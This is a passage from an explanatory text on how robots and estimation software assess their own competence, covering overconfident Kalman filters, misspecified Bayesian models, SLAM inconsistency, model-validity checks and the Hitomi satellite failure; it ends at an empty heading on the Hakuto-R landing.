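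Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, built a distance-based check for a robot that has to find people indoors. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software computes

P(known) = exp(−D² / S²)

where D is the distance to the most similar place already in memory. The researchers set S with a large collection of photographs of places, so that a place at the typical distance from its nearest neighbour scores about 0.5. A place at half that distance then scores 0.84 and one at twice the distance 0.06. Below a chosen threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer with the image. Above it, the robot reuses the answer for the nearest stored place.

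Burghouts and colleagues tried this on camera images recorded by a robot in an office building. The robot's memory was empty at the start, so it asked the person whether it could find people in the corridor, and the person said yes. It applied the answer to other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory it asked once more, and the person said no, because desks and chairs hid people who were sitting down. On a second pass the robot rated itself correctly in both places without help. The researchers give no error rates, so the test shows that the idea can work but not how often it does.

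The person reports whether the robot actually succeeds, which the images can't show. But the software links that answer to how a place looks. If several people sat on the corridor floor behind boxes, the scene might still look enough like the stored corridor to count as known, and the robot would reuse the "yes" even though the task had become as hard as the one in the laboratory.

Something similar happened in one dataset that Lawal and colleagues used. A cheap air-quality sensor stood next to an accurate instrument, and the models learned from spring-to-autumn data to convert its readings into a carbon monoxide level. In winter the relation between the two changed with the weather and the sensor's age, and one method's coverage fell from above 93% to about 70% for the whole winter. On any one input, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the earlier range, so checking each input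 separately would have raised almost no alarms. Weighted conformal prediction, which compares all the inputs jointly, did better. It gave no answer for 68% of the winter hours and covered 95% of the rest.

Disagreement between models can also understate error. Under hard shift, the ensemble in the same benchmark gave wider ranges where its errors were larger, which helped rank cases by risk. But the ranges were still too narrow and covered only 60% of true values. As in the ten-move example, the models can all give the same wrong answer, here by extending a trend in the same way.

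A detector that uses a network's internal representation depends on that representation changing when the input does. Lehmann and colleagues found that the representations of encoders trained on satellite and aerial images often changed little when the images were distorted, although these encoders lost as much useful information as the others. When images were strongly displaced, they also made confident errors on 14% of all test images, compared with 6% for general-purpose encoders. The researchers nevertheless consider distance in the representation a more promising warning sign than confidence. Their evidence is a correlation, and one of the encoders whose representations changed little was the least overconfident of all.

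Unfamiliar input does not prove that a machine's model is wrong. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rare event is evidence for the model if it occurs as often as the model predicts. A robot that stops to ask about every rare but harmless sight will soon annoy its operator.

### When different situations look identical to the agent

No detector of unfamiliar input can help if the machine's representation leaves out what matters. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car's software represents a street with an ambulance and a street without one as the same state. That state occurred thousands of times in training, so its distance to the training data is zero, and the car drives on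 when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator wouldn't change this.

The "blind spots" in the title are simulator states in which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one matching real situation. The method finds them with the help of a teacher who can see the real situation. The teacher either watches the agent act and steps in when it does something unacceptable, or demonstrates the task while the software records where the agent would have acted differently.

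Both kinds of feedback are hard to interpret. The teacher may approve of driving on in 50 streets and object in the 51st, where there is an ambulance, and all 51 judgements count towards the same simulator state. No number of approvals proves that state safe, because one objection is enough to mark it as unsafe. Demonstrations are also ambiguous because the agent's action may differ from the teacher's and still be acceptable. The researchers therefore used a statistical procedure to estimate the reliability of the labels and the likely true label of each state. They then trained a classifier to extend the results to states that the teacher had not judged. This works only if unsafe states share something that the agent can observe. For example, an agent with no concept of an ambulance might still register a vehicle's size and colour.

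The team tested the method on two simple video games. In one, the agent catches falling fruit, but in the "real" version some fruit is bad and the agent can't tell which. When the teacher judged randomly chosen states and accepted only the best action, the classifier identified unsafe states almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99 even on new states. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe states found, and 1 is perfect.) With demonstrations or corrections, which are more realistic, the score on new states was between 0.45 and 0.48. When the teacher tolerated small mistakes, corrections scored 0.52, while demonstrations scored 0.27 or less.

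In the other game, the agent steers a bird between pipes whose material it can't observe, and flying high near copper pipes is dangerous. The agent asks the teacher for the right action whenever the classifier predicts an unsafe state. These are the results with a tolerant teacher:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| It always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
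| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference as an error | −186.46 | 23% |
| It never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, after the teacher had excused acceptable differences | −373.46 | 5% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking about only one decision in seven. The last row is more surprising. The agent had more accurate labels than in the row for unreviewed demonstrations, but it did worse than an agent that never asked. A good demonstrator flies low near copper pipes from the start, so it never enters the dangerous states. After the review, differences from the demonstrator at the start of each flight counted as safe, so the agent flew high without asking and reached states it had no feedback about. Corrections come from the agent's own flights, so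 they cover the states its mistakes lead to.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the best actions, not a person who might react late or overlook a mistake. Even after training on the feedback, the agent lacks the feature that would let it tell copper from steel, so it has to ask in every state where the difference might matter, including many where the pipe turns out to be steel. Designers can lower the threshold for asking if errors do much more harm than questions, but the agent will then interrupt the operator more often.

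## Dynamics the model leaves out

A machine can measure the right quantity and still get it wrong because its model leaves out how the quantity changes. Engineers use the term "unmodelled dynamics" for real effects on the machine's behaviour that its model has no term for, such as a tyre slowly losing air. A model with a gap like this is usually misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters describes the real process. More data then helps the software find the best available setting, but that setting is still wrong.

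### A filter that reports its own error

Israelsen and Ahmed offer the Kalman filter as an analogy for sound self-assessment. A simple version of the filter also shows how a reported error can become inaccurate.

Suppose a delivery robot's compass sits slightly crooked in its mount, and a filter estimates the offset in degrees. Each reading, z, compares the compass with the direction of travel according to satellite positioning, and has a random error with variance R. Before the reading, the filter has an estimate, x, and a variance, P, which is the expected squared error of x. It then computes

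K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The gain, K, is the fraction of the gap between reading and estimate that the filter corrects. Between readings, the filter can add process noise, Q, to the variance to allow for random changes in the offset.

The reading z appears only in the formula for the new estimate. The gain and the variance depend on P, R and Q, and engineers choose the starting P and the other two values in advance, so they could calculate every variance the filter will report before they switch the robot on. The filter reports the same error whether the readings agree closely or scatter widely. This is also true of filters that track many quantities, if the system is linear, meaning that changes and readings depend on those quantities in fixed proportions. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (Nishimura, 1970), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion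 Laboratory, gives the general equation, which contains the assumed noise and the assumed dynamics but no readings. The report distinguishes the "computed" covariance, which the filter reports, from the "actual" covariance, which describes the error the filter makes when its model is wrong.

Suppose the engineers assume that the offset is constant, so they set Q to 0. They set R to 1, which is correct, and begin with no information about the offset. The estimate is the average of all readings so far, and the reported variance after n readings is 1/n. But the mount is loose, and the compass turns by another 0.05 degrees between readings. The average therefore lags behind the current offset by an expected 0.05 × (n − 1) / 2 degrees after n readings.

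| Readings | Reported standard deviation | Expected error | Error in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32° | 0.2° | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.20° | 0.6° | 3 |
| 100 | 0.10° | 2.5° | 25 |
| 400 | 0.05° | 10.0° | 200 |

After ten readings, nobody would notice a problem. After 100, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, although its estimate is about 2.5 degrees too low. The reported standard deviation keeps shrinking with each further reading as the actual error grows.

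The filter corrects itself, but too slowly. The gain at the hundredth reading is 1/100. That reading is on average 2.5 degrees above the estimate, so the filter raises the estimate by 0.025 degrees, while the offset grows by 0.05. In the limit, a reported variance of zero gives a gain of zero, as PSAS's *KalmanIntro*, a tutorial from a student aerospace group, points out, and new readings then have no effect. Nearly all the readings now lie on the same side of the estimate, which is clear evidence of trouble, but the variance formula doesn't use it. Some filters even reject readings that disagree too much with their predictions.

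This error can easily distort a competence report. If the robot steers straight across a 20-metre square with its compass 2.5 degrees off, it ends up about 86 centimetres to one side. If its software simulates the crossing with the reported 0.1 degrees, the simulated robot typically misses by 3.5 centimetres, and almost every run succeeds.

### When more data makes a wrong model surer

Something similar happens to many statistical models. In Bayesian statistics, the software starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values, and updates it with data to get a posterior. If one of the parameter values is true, the posterior normally narrows around it.

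Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens when no member of the model family is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes the case where this set has a single member. The posterior then narrows around the value that best approximates the truth, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence is the average difference between the logarithm of an observation's true probability and the logarithm of its probability under the model. Maximum likelihood, the most common non-Bayesian method, leads to the same value.

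For example, suppose a robot slips on 1% of its moves when its hold is empty and on 19% when the hold is full, and it makes half of its deliveries with a full hold. Its self-model has a single slip rate for all loads. After 1,000 deliveries of ten moves each, its posterior for that rate centres on 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The robot reports a 35% chance of completing any delivery without a slip. The true chance is 90% with an empty hold and 12% with a full one. After 100,000 deliveries, the standard deviation is 0.03 points and the robot still reports 35%.

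The theorem requires that the least bad value be unique, that the model's probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, that the prior give some weight to values near the least bad one, and that statistical tests be able to tell that value from distant ones. The main results also assume independent observations from one unchanging process, so they do not strictly cover the drifting compass. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that the usual condition on the prior is not enough when the model is wrong. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews simulations in which the posterior did not settle on the best single member. This can happen when the family is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two members may fall outside it. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*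 (Brunel, 2026) removes the need for technical smoothness assumptions when the logarithms of the prior and of the model's probabilities are concave in the parameters.

If two values fit the data equally badly, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose a lift works on half of a robot's visits, but the robot's model allows only 40% or 60%. Each visit when the lift works multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each visit when it fails divides them by 1.5. The difference between the number of successes and failures varies at random and tends to get larger with more visits. After 10,000 visits, there is about a 91% chance that the posterior puts more than 99% probability on one of the two values. The favoured value can later change, so an operator who checked at different times could see high confidence in contradictory answers.

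The posterior can have the wrong width even if it is read only as an estimate of the least bad value. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a reported 95% range contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. Statisticians can correct the width with the "sandwich" covariance, which accounts for how much the data actually scatter. But in the slip example, the corrected range would still be centered around 10%, and no single slip rate is right for both loads.

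### Why parameter uncertainty misses missing structure

A machine cannot protect its operator just by reporting how uncertain it is about its own parameters. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, show why with the example of a road that splits. A car's software learns where drivers go when one lane becomes two. It assumes that their positions follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak in the middle.

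Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of the divider and half pass 2 metres to the right. The best-fitting normal distribution peaks at the divider, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so if the car steers for the most likely position, it hits the divider. According to this model, 38% of drivers pass within a metre of the divider, where nobody drives. With 10,000 recorded drivers, the software can estimate the position of the peak to within about 2 centimetres, so its parameter uncertainty is tiny.

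The model in this example reports a wide spread of outcomes, but the shape of its distribution is wrong. Neither the 2 metres nor the 2 centimetres reveals this error, and an ensemble of normal distributions would miss it too. Kato and colleagues note that many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the parameters, which leaves out any error in the choice of model. Others include that error in the definition, but their methods may still not measure it.

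A distribution with two peaks would solve this problem, and a larger family of models is more likely to contain something close to the truth. But the best member of a large family is harder to find with limited data. Kato and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, the error from leaving out the truth, and variance, the error from choosing the wrong member. They add that it is not yet clear whether anyone can estimate the two errors separately in practice. Neural networks face the same trade-off. In theory, a large enough network can represent almost any relationship, but training may not find it.

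### Robots that became too sure of their maps

Robot mapping is a well-documented case of a reported error that becomes too small. A robot in an unknown place has to build a map and find its own position on it at the same time, a problem called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). From the late 1980s, researchers did this with a Kalman filter that tracks the robot and all its landmarks together, and they widely assumed the method was sound.

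In 2001, Julier and Uhlmann proved in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* that the theory fails even for a vehicle that stands still. Their vehicle measures the distance and direction of a landmark relative to itself. These measurements contain no information about which way the vehicle faces on the map, so its uncertainty about its heading should not change. In their simulation, the heading began with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. By the end, the reported variance had fallen below 6% of its initial value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees.

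The equations for the vehicle and its sensor were correct, but the filter's approximation of them caused an error. Distance and direction depend on position through curved functions, and the filter replaces each curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the current estimate. When the vehicle first detects the landmark, the filter uses one set of slopes to place it on the map. At the next reading, noise has shifted the estimated angle a little, so the slopes are slightly different. The terms for the vehicle's heading would cancel if the slopes were identical. Because the slopes differ, the filter treats the remainder as information about the heading and reduces the heading variance. The variance now depends indirectly on the readings, unlike in the linear case, but this dependence makes the reported confidence less accurate.

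Assuming noisier readings does not fix the problem. Julier and Uhlmann showed that if the vehicle's estimate changes at one finite level of assumed noise, it changes at every finite level.

In another simulation, a vehicle drove in a circle among five landmarks. For the first 3,000 time steps, the errors stayed within two of the standard deviations calculated by the filter, which appeared to work well. Before step 5,000, the errors had exceeded that limit. Most published experiments showed only a few hundred steps. The few long ones used a compass, which supplies real information about the heading and greatly slows the divergence. A test of ordinary length would therefore have made the filter's estimate of its own accuracy look correct.

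Later work traced much of the inconsistency to uncertainty in the robot's heading when it first detects a landmark. Some remedies build the map in small local frames, where the heading uncertainty starts low. Others compute the slopes at the first estimate of each landmark and keep them fixed, or repeatedly solve for the whole path with fresh slopes. These methods improve the calculation but usually keep the assumption that landmarks don't move. If a robot uses a parked van as a landmark and the van moves, the map can again be wrong in a way the model leaves out.

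### A robot that works out its own body

If a wrong self-model causes the false report, the machine could try to learn a new model. In 2006, a team at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that did this after losing part of a leg. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two sensors for body tilt. Its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together.

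The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts. The software then searches for 15 candidate self-models that would explain the recording, each a simulated body with a particular arrangement of limbs. It looks for a movement for which the candidates' predictions differ most, because that movement will rule out the most candidates. The robot performs the movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit all the recordings so far. After 16 cycles, the software uses the most accurate candidate to plan a way of walking.

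The team ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two versions that chose movements at random. The best final model had the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of the 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions. The team then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving the leg 9.7 centimetres long. The procedure's estimates of the new length were off by an average of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. With a revised model, the robot found a different gait and could walk forward again. Each run took 16 physical movements, whereas learning by trial and error on the real machine can take hundreds or thousands.

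This improves on a fixed self-model, but 17 of the 30 runs still ended with a wrong model of the body. The software can't compare its models with the true body, so the team tested whether disagreement among the candidate models could serve as a warning. It helped somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between disagreement and actual error, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the runs by error perfectly.

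The experiment did not test damage that the models could not represent. Before the damage, the software could consider any flat arrangement of eight limbs. Afterwards, it could change only the sizes of the limbs, which was enough to represent the damage tested, a shortened leg. If a leg had bent sideways instead, no candidate would have had the right shape. The software would probably have chosen the lengths that best reproduced the tilt readings, perhaps by making the bent leg shorter. The 15 candidates could all have converged on that length, and their agreement would have wrongly suggested that they were accurate.

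The results already included a milder case of this, in which the real robot did not travel exactly as far as its self-model predicted, even with a good model of its limbs. The team attributed the differences in its gait mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. Changing the limb lengths in the self-model would not correct a wrong assumption about friction.

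### What engineers add, and what it costs

Engineers usually correct an overconfident filter by adding process noise. This keeps the gain from shrinking towards zero, so new readings continue to affect the estimate. In the compass example, the results after 100 readings would be as follows. The errors are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that includes both the lag and the random noise.

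| Assumed random change per reading | Reported error | Actual error if the mount is loose | Actual error if the mount is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10° | 2.5° | 0.10° |
| 0.05° | 0.22° | 1.0° | 0.16° |
| 0.20° | 0.43° | 0.39° | 0.32° |

With an assumed change of 0.2 degrees, the reported error is about right for the loose mount, but a robot with a firm mount now has about three times the error it would have with no process noise. In the middle row, the engineers have guessed the size of the drift exactly, yet the real error is still more than four times the reported one. This is because process noise represents random steps, which partly cancel out, while the compass always turns in the same direction, so its steps add up.

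Nishimura proved that a filter's reported variance is never smaller than the actual variance if engineers don't understate the initial uncertainty, the process noise or the measurement noise. But the proof assumes correct equations for how the system changes and how the readings depend on it. The compass filter has the wrong equation for how the offset changes, so it has no such guarantee. Overstating the uncertainties can also make the estimate worse. In one of Nishimura's examples, a filter tracked a spacecraft's position from distance measurements, and when the assumed initial variance in speed was ten times too large, the actual error in position rose well above that of a correctly designed filter.

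A more direct solution is to add the missing term, a steady rate of drift. If the filter estimates this rate too, it reports an error of 0.2 degrees after 100 readings, which is correct for both the loose and the firm mount. For the firm mount, the solution again increases the error, this time to twice what it would be in a model without drift. The engineers must also have thought of drift beforehand, and the new model is still wrong if the mount suddenly jumps by 3 degrees.

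When engineers suspect an error but can't say what causes it, they can add a discrepancy term, an unknown function for the difference between the model's predictions and the real process. The software learns this function from data along with the ordinary parameters. But the data may not determine how much of a reading comes from each term. If both the compass and the satellite direction can drift, the software can learn only the difference between the two drifts. The discrepancy may also change in conditions where the robot has no readings, and predictions there depend on what the engineers assumed about the function.

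Robust design requires the plan to work for every error within a chosen range, so the robot doesn't need to estimate the error. For a compass error of up to 5 degrees either way, a robot that crosses the 20-metre square needs about 1.7 metres of clear space on each side. It would refuse narrower routes, including many that it could complete with a firm mount. The margin protects it only up to 5 degrees, and the error of the original filter, which assumes a constant offset, exceeds that after about 200 readings.

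## How model-validity checks work and how they fail in use

Nearly all of the drifting compass's first hundred readings lay on the same side of the filter's estimate, which was strong evidence that the filter's model was wrong. A validity check uses such evidence by comparing the model's predictions with what the machine observes and raising an alarm when they differ too much. But each check compares only certain quantities over a certain period, so a wrong model can pass if its errors affect other quantities or take longer to appear.

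### Comparing the model with logged moves

A goodness-of-fit test measures how well a model accounts for records of what happened. Israelsen and colleagues explain that, for a Markov decision process, the machine logs the state, action and reward at each step of each task, and the test measures how probable such a log would be if the model were right. If the logged states, actions and rewards mean the same as those in the model, the test only has to check the transition probabilities. The policy doesn't need to be good, because the test compares the model with what followed each action, whether or not the action was wise.

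Suppose a robot has logged 1,000 moves, and its model gives a slip rate of 1%. The model predicts about 10 slips and 990 good moves, but the log contains 100 slips and 900 good moves. The chi-squared statistic, a common measure of fit, takes the squared difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

(100 − 10)² / 10 + (900 − 990)² / 990 ≈ 818

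If the model were right, the total would exceed 6.6 in only one log in a hundred, so a total of 818 leaves no doubt that the model is wrong.

The errors a test misses depend on what the engineer counts. The robot slips on 1% of its moves with an empty hold and 19% with a full one, but its self-model uses a single slip rate of 10%. If half of its deliveries are with a full hold, about 10% of all logged moves are slips, so a test that counts single moves finds no error. A test that counts whole deliveries would reveal the error, because the model predicts that 35% of ten-move deliveries have no slip, while the log would show about 51%.

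Statisticians have well-established goodness-of-fit tests for cases where engineers can write down the transition probabilities and the machine observes the full state. But many modern systems use a simulator or a neural network that produces the next state without listing those probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues regard goodness-of-fit testing for these systems as an open problem, especially when the state has many variables.

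The test also needs logs, so it isn't available before a first task, when the dispatcher knows least about how the robot will perform.

### The surprise index

A machine can also check its model during a task by comparing each new observation with what the model predicted for that moment. Conlon and colleagues do this with the surprise index. For an observed event e, the index is the total probability of all events that the model considers less probable than e:

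SI(e) = sum of p(x) over all x with p(x) < p(e)

Suppose the model gives the robot a 70% chance of seeing no craters at a certain step, a 20% chance of seeing one, a 7% chance of seeing two and a 3% chance of seeing three. If the robot sees two, the only less probable outcome was three, so the index is 0.03. If it sees one, two and three were both less probable, so the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. A low index means a surprising observation. The index resembles the p-value in statistics, which also becomes small when the data fit a hypothesis badly.

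Before the task, the software simulates the whole run, stores the predicted distribution for each time step and reports its confidence. At each step of the real run, it computes the index for several chosen variables and takes the lowest value. If that falls below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.05, the software simulates the rest of the task from the current state and reports a new confidence. In the rescue-robot experiment, the variables were the numbers of craters and dust zones within ten grid squares of the robot, so the software could raise an alarm before the robot reached a new crater.

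Reassessing helped the robot when the researchers moved the obstacles. In another experiment, they gave it a single goal and changed the difficulty twice. In one version, they added obstacles at step 10 and removed them all at step 30. In the other, they removed the obstacles first and later added new ones. Across 100 runs of each version, the robot's reported confidence fell when the task got harder and rose when it got easier.

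False alarms do little harm in this design. In the crater example, two or three craters would appear in 10% of checks even if the model were exactly right. Each time, the software would run more simulations and probably arrive at about the same confidence.

Missed errors are a bigger concern. The index covers only the variables that the designers chose, so one based on the number of craters in view would miss a worn wheel. Even after an alarm, the software uses the same model to produce its new report. Suppose the dispatcher accepts one slip in a ten-move delivery, and the robot slips on its third move. A slip is the least probable result of a move, so its index is 0 and the software reassesses. Using the modelled slip rate of 1%, it reports a 93% chance of completing the other seven moves without a slip, but at the true rate of 10% the chance is 48%. Conlon and colleagues didn't test such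 a case, because their robot's model had the correct rules of movement.

A check that tests one observation at a time can also miss slow drift. At the fiftieth compass reading, the average gap between reading and estimate is 1.25 degrees, only slightly more than the normal scatter of a single reading. About 24% of readings at that point would have an index below 0.05, compared with 5% under a correct model. An engineer could detect the drift much sooner by adding up all the gaps so far, each divided by its expected spread. By the fiftieth reading, that sum would typically be more than four standard deviations from zero. Restarting the predictions after each alarm, as the rescue robot's software does, makes drift harder to detect because the gap then has to build up again.

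*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) applies the approach to deciding when to change a robot's level of autonomy, which can range from full independence to full human control. Here, a missed alarm could leave the robot in charge of a task it can no longer do.

### Tracking the designers' assumptions

Designers can also check directly whether the conditions they relied on still hold. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues call this assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022), and Cao, Gautam and colleagues develop it further in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023). The designers list what the robot's decision-making algorithms assume about its surroundings, hardware and task, and write a small program to check each assumption while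 the robot works. For a delivery robot, the list might include a dry floor, wheels that turn as far as the software commands, and a map that matches what the camera sees. The robot then bases its self-assessment on how well the assumptions hold.

When a check tests a specific assumption, its alarm points to a cause, so the dispatcher learns that the floor is wet and not just that something is unusual. Some assumptions are also easy to check before the robot's first delivery, when it has no logs for a goodness-of-fit test.

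Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can list every assumption that needs checking. A sophisticated agent rests on an enormous number of assumptions, and the programs that check them could need more computing power than the decision-making itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. Even when a check finds a false assumption, that doesn't establish whether the task will fail. If the gang's vehicle breaks down, for example, the doughnut truck may arrive safely although several of its assumptions were false. Conlon and colleagues similarly object that such monitoring shows the machine's condition at one moment but doesn't predict how that condition will affect the outcome. A wet floor, for example, may make a delivery hopeless or only slightly slower.

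*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) provides evidence that assumptions about progress are especially worth listing. It examines AI agents that write programs and declare the assumptions behind them, so that a false assumption raises an alarm. In one set of 16 programs, all the assumptions concerned mechanisms, such as movement or refilling. In two other sets of 16, every program also declared at least one assumption that the mission would progress within a certain time. Without the alarms about progress, these two sets would have missed 70% and 72% of failures, about the same share as the first set. With only those alarms, they would have missed 11% and 18%.

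A deadline works well because many different faults delay the mission, including faults that nobody thought to put on the list. But progress assumptions raised false alarms in 9% of the episodes in which nothing had changed, compared with 1% for the other assumptions. A missed deadline also gives little information about the cause, so an operator would still want the alarms about mechanisms. And a deadline can only reveal failures that delay the mission, so it would not have warned the dispatcher about a robot that arrives on time with damaged goods.

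### How long an alarm takes

Even a check that measures the right quantity needs time to distinguish a wrong model from bad luck. Suppose a robot makes ten moves per delivery, and its software counts slips. Its model gives a slip rate of 1% per move, but the true rate is 10%. A single slip is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because even at a 1% rate, about one delivery in ten would include at least one slip. An engineer might therefore set the alarm to go off at two or more slips. The table shows how this rule and some alternatives perform.

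| Moves watched | Slips needed for an alarm | False alarms if the rate is 1% | Alarms if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 61% |
| 50 | 2 | 8.9% | 97% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 89% |

Over ten moves, the two-slip rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it catches a tenfold error only about a quarter of the time. Over twenty moves, it catches the error 61% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Catching nearly nine errors in ten at a similar false-alarm rate requires monitoring 50 moves and raising the alarm threshold to three slips.

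If a single slip spoils a delivery, the two-slip alarm always comes too late to save the delivery in progress. At the true slip rate, about 65% of deliveries fail, and in three out of five of these failures the robot slips only once, so there is no alarm. The second slip comes on average at the twentieth move, by which time the robot has made two deliveries and the dispatcher has relied on two wrong reports.

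Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the true slip rate is 2%, the robot slips twice as often as its model predicts, but the two-slip rule would raise an alarm in only 6% of twenty-move periods.

An operator also needs to know how common wrong models are to interpret an alarm. Suppose one robot in a hundred has a slip rate of 10% and the others have 1%. Over twenty moves, the faulty robots account for only about a quarter of the alarms, because there are so many more healthy robots to raise false ones. The dispatcher could reasonably order an inspection after an alarm, but not assume that the robot is faulty.

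### Discarding readings that disagree

Many navigation systems ignore surprising readings, a practice called gating. Before a filter updates its estimate, it compares the gap between the reading and the estimate with the expected spread of that gap, √(P + R), where P is the filter's reported variance and R is the variance of the sensor noise. If the gap is more than, say, three times the expected spread, the filter discards the reading as a sensor fault. With a correct model and Gaussian noise, it discards about one good reading in 370.

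Designers have good reason to use a gate, because sensors fail. A reflection can make a rangefinder report the wrong distance, and a damaged instrument can give meaningless readings for hours. Suppose the tenth compass reading is wrong by 90 degrees. The filter's gain at that point is 1/10, so without a gate that reading would move the estimate by 9 degrees.

But the gate relies on the estimate being roughly right, so that a large gap is more likely to come from the reading. In the drifting compass example, the filter has no gate, and at the hundredth reading its estimate is about 2.5 degrees too low. A three-standard-deviation gate applied at that point would discard the roughly 30% of readings that disagree most with the wrong estimate, even though the sensor is working correctly. The remaining readings would average 2.0 degrees above the estimate instead of 2.5, so they would also correct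 it less.

If the gate had operated from the beginning, it would have discarded some useful readings earlier, and the estimate would lag even further behind. The gate discards more correct readings as the gap grows. At 5 degrees it discards about 98% of them, so the filter uses almost no data from the instrument that could correct it.

### The loss of Hitomi

The Japanese space agency lost an X-ray satellite, Hitomi, on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the failure from telemetry and simulations. Hitomi tracked its orientation with gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and a star tracker, which determines orientation from the positions of stars. Small errors in the gyroscopes add up over time, so a Kalman filter compared the two instruments' readings to estimate the gyroscopes' error. The software could subtract that error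 even when the star tracker had no data.

Early that morning, the satellite turned towards a new target. As the turn was ending, the Earth blocked the star tracker's view for about 40 minutes. At about 04:10 Japanese time, the star tracker found its stars and the filter restarted. The designers had chosen a high gain for restarts so that observations could resume quickly. The high gain also made the estimated gyroscope error much too large for a short time after a restart, until further star-tracker readings corrected it. This had caused no harm after earlier turns. This time, the star tracker lost the stars again almost immediately, probably because too few were bright enough to meet a default setting that engineers had not yet adjusted.

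The filter's estimate of the gyroscope error stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was not rotating, but the software subtracted this supposed error from the gyroscope readings and concluded that it was. The software then tried to stop the rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels whose spin turns the satellite. This made the satellite actually rotate, at about 21.7 degrees per hour.

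By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again and could have revealed the mistake, but the software ignored the tracker's readings whenever the two estimates of orientation differed by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, a 1-degree difference builds up in less than three minutes, so the readings were already outside the limit. The software kept rejecting them as the satellite turned further from its target.

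JAXA explains the 1-degree rule by saying that the star tracker sometimes produced noisy readings and that the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without it, so the designers expected ground staff to have time to deal with any problem. This is sensible if the estimate of the gyroscopes' error is good when the filter starts rejecting star tracker readings. The designers had not allowed for the rejections starting when that estimate was far off.

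Several other measures could have caught the error:

- A sun sensor could have shown that the satellite had turned away from the sun. The designers did not use it to detect this, because it measured accurately over only 20 degrees while normal operation required 30, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary switches to safe mode. The software instead calculated the sun's direction from its own wrong estimate of orientation.
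- An automatic alarm could have reported that the filter was no longer using star-tracker data. The team discussed this and left the task to ground staff, but didn't communicate the procedure well enough.
- A second star tracker was on board, but the team was using only one at the time because it had not finished adjusting the settings.
- Telemetry from 05:49 onwards showed the wrong orientation and reduced power. The overseas stations were only measuring the satellite's distance during those passes, and nobody was monitoring its condition.

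The false rotation alone did not break up the satellite. Magnetic coils normally slow the reaction wheels when the wheels have stored too much momentum, but the coils did not work properly with a wrong orientation. Shortly after 10:04 the wheels reached their limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters. With correct settings, the thrusters would have stopped the rotation and pointed the solar panels at the sun.

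The thruster settings had been wrong for almost a month. A support company had calculated new ones on 25 February because the satellite was about to extend a long boom, which would change how its mass was distributed. One software tool gave some of the values as negative numbers, which an operator had to enter as positive numbers in another tool. The operator was doing this for the first time, had no manual, and left the minus signs in. Nobody checked the new settings in the simulator, and JAXA had them sent to the satellite on 28 February.

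The thrusters made the satellite spin faster when they fired. JAXA estimates that the solar panels and the boom broke off at about 10:37. The weakest of these parts could withstand a spin of 90 degrees per second, about 15,000 times the speed of the original false rotation. The break-up therefore required both errors. The wrong orientation led the software to use the thrusters, whose wrong settings then turned a slow rotation into a destructive one. With correct settings, Hitomi would probably have survived with the loss of some hours of observation. But the bad settings would have been just as dangerous if another fault had triggered the same safe mode.

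### The Hakuto-R Mission 1 landing

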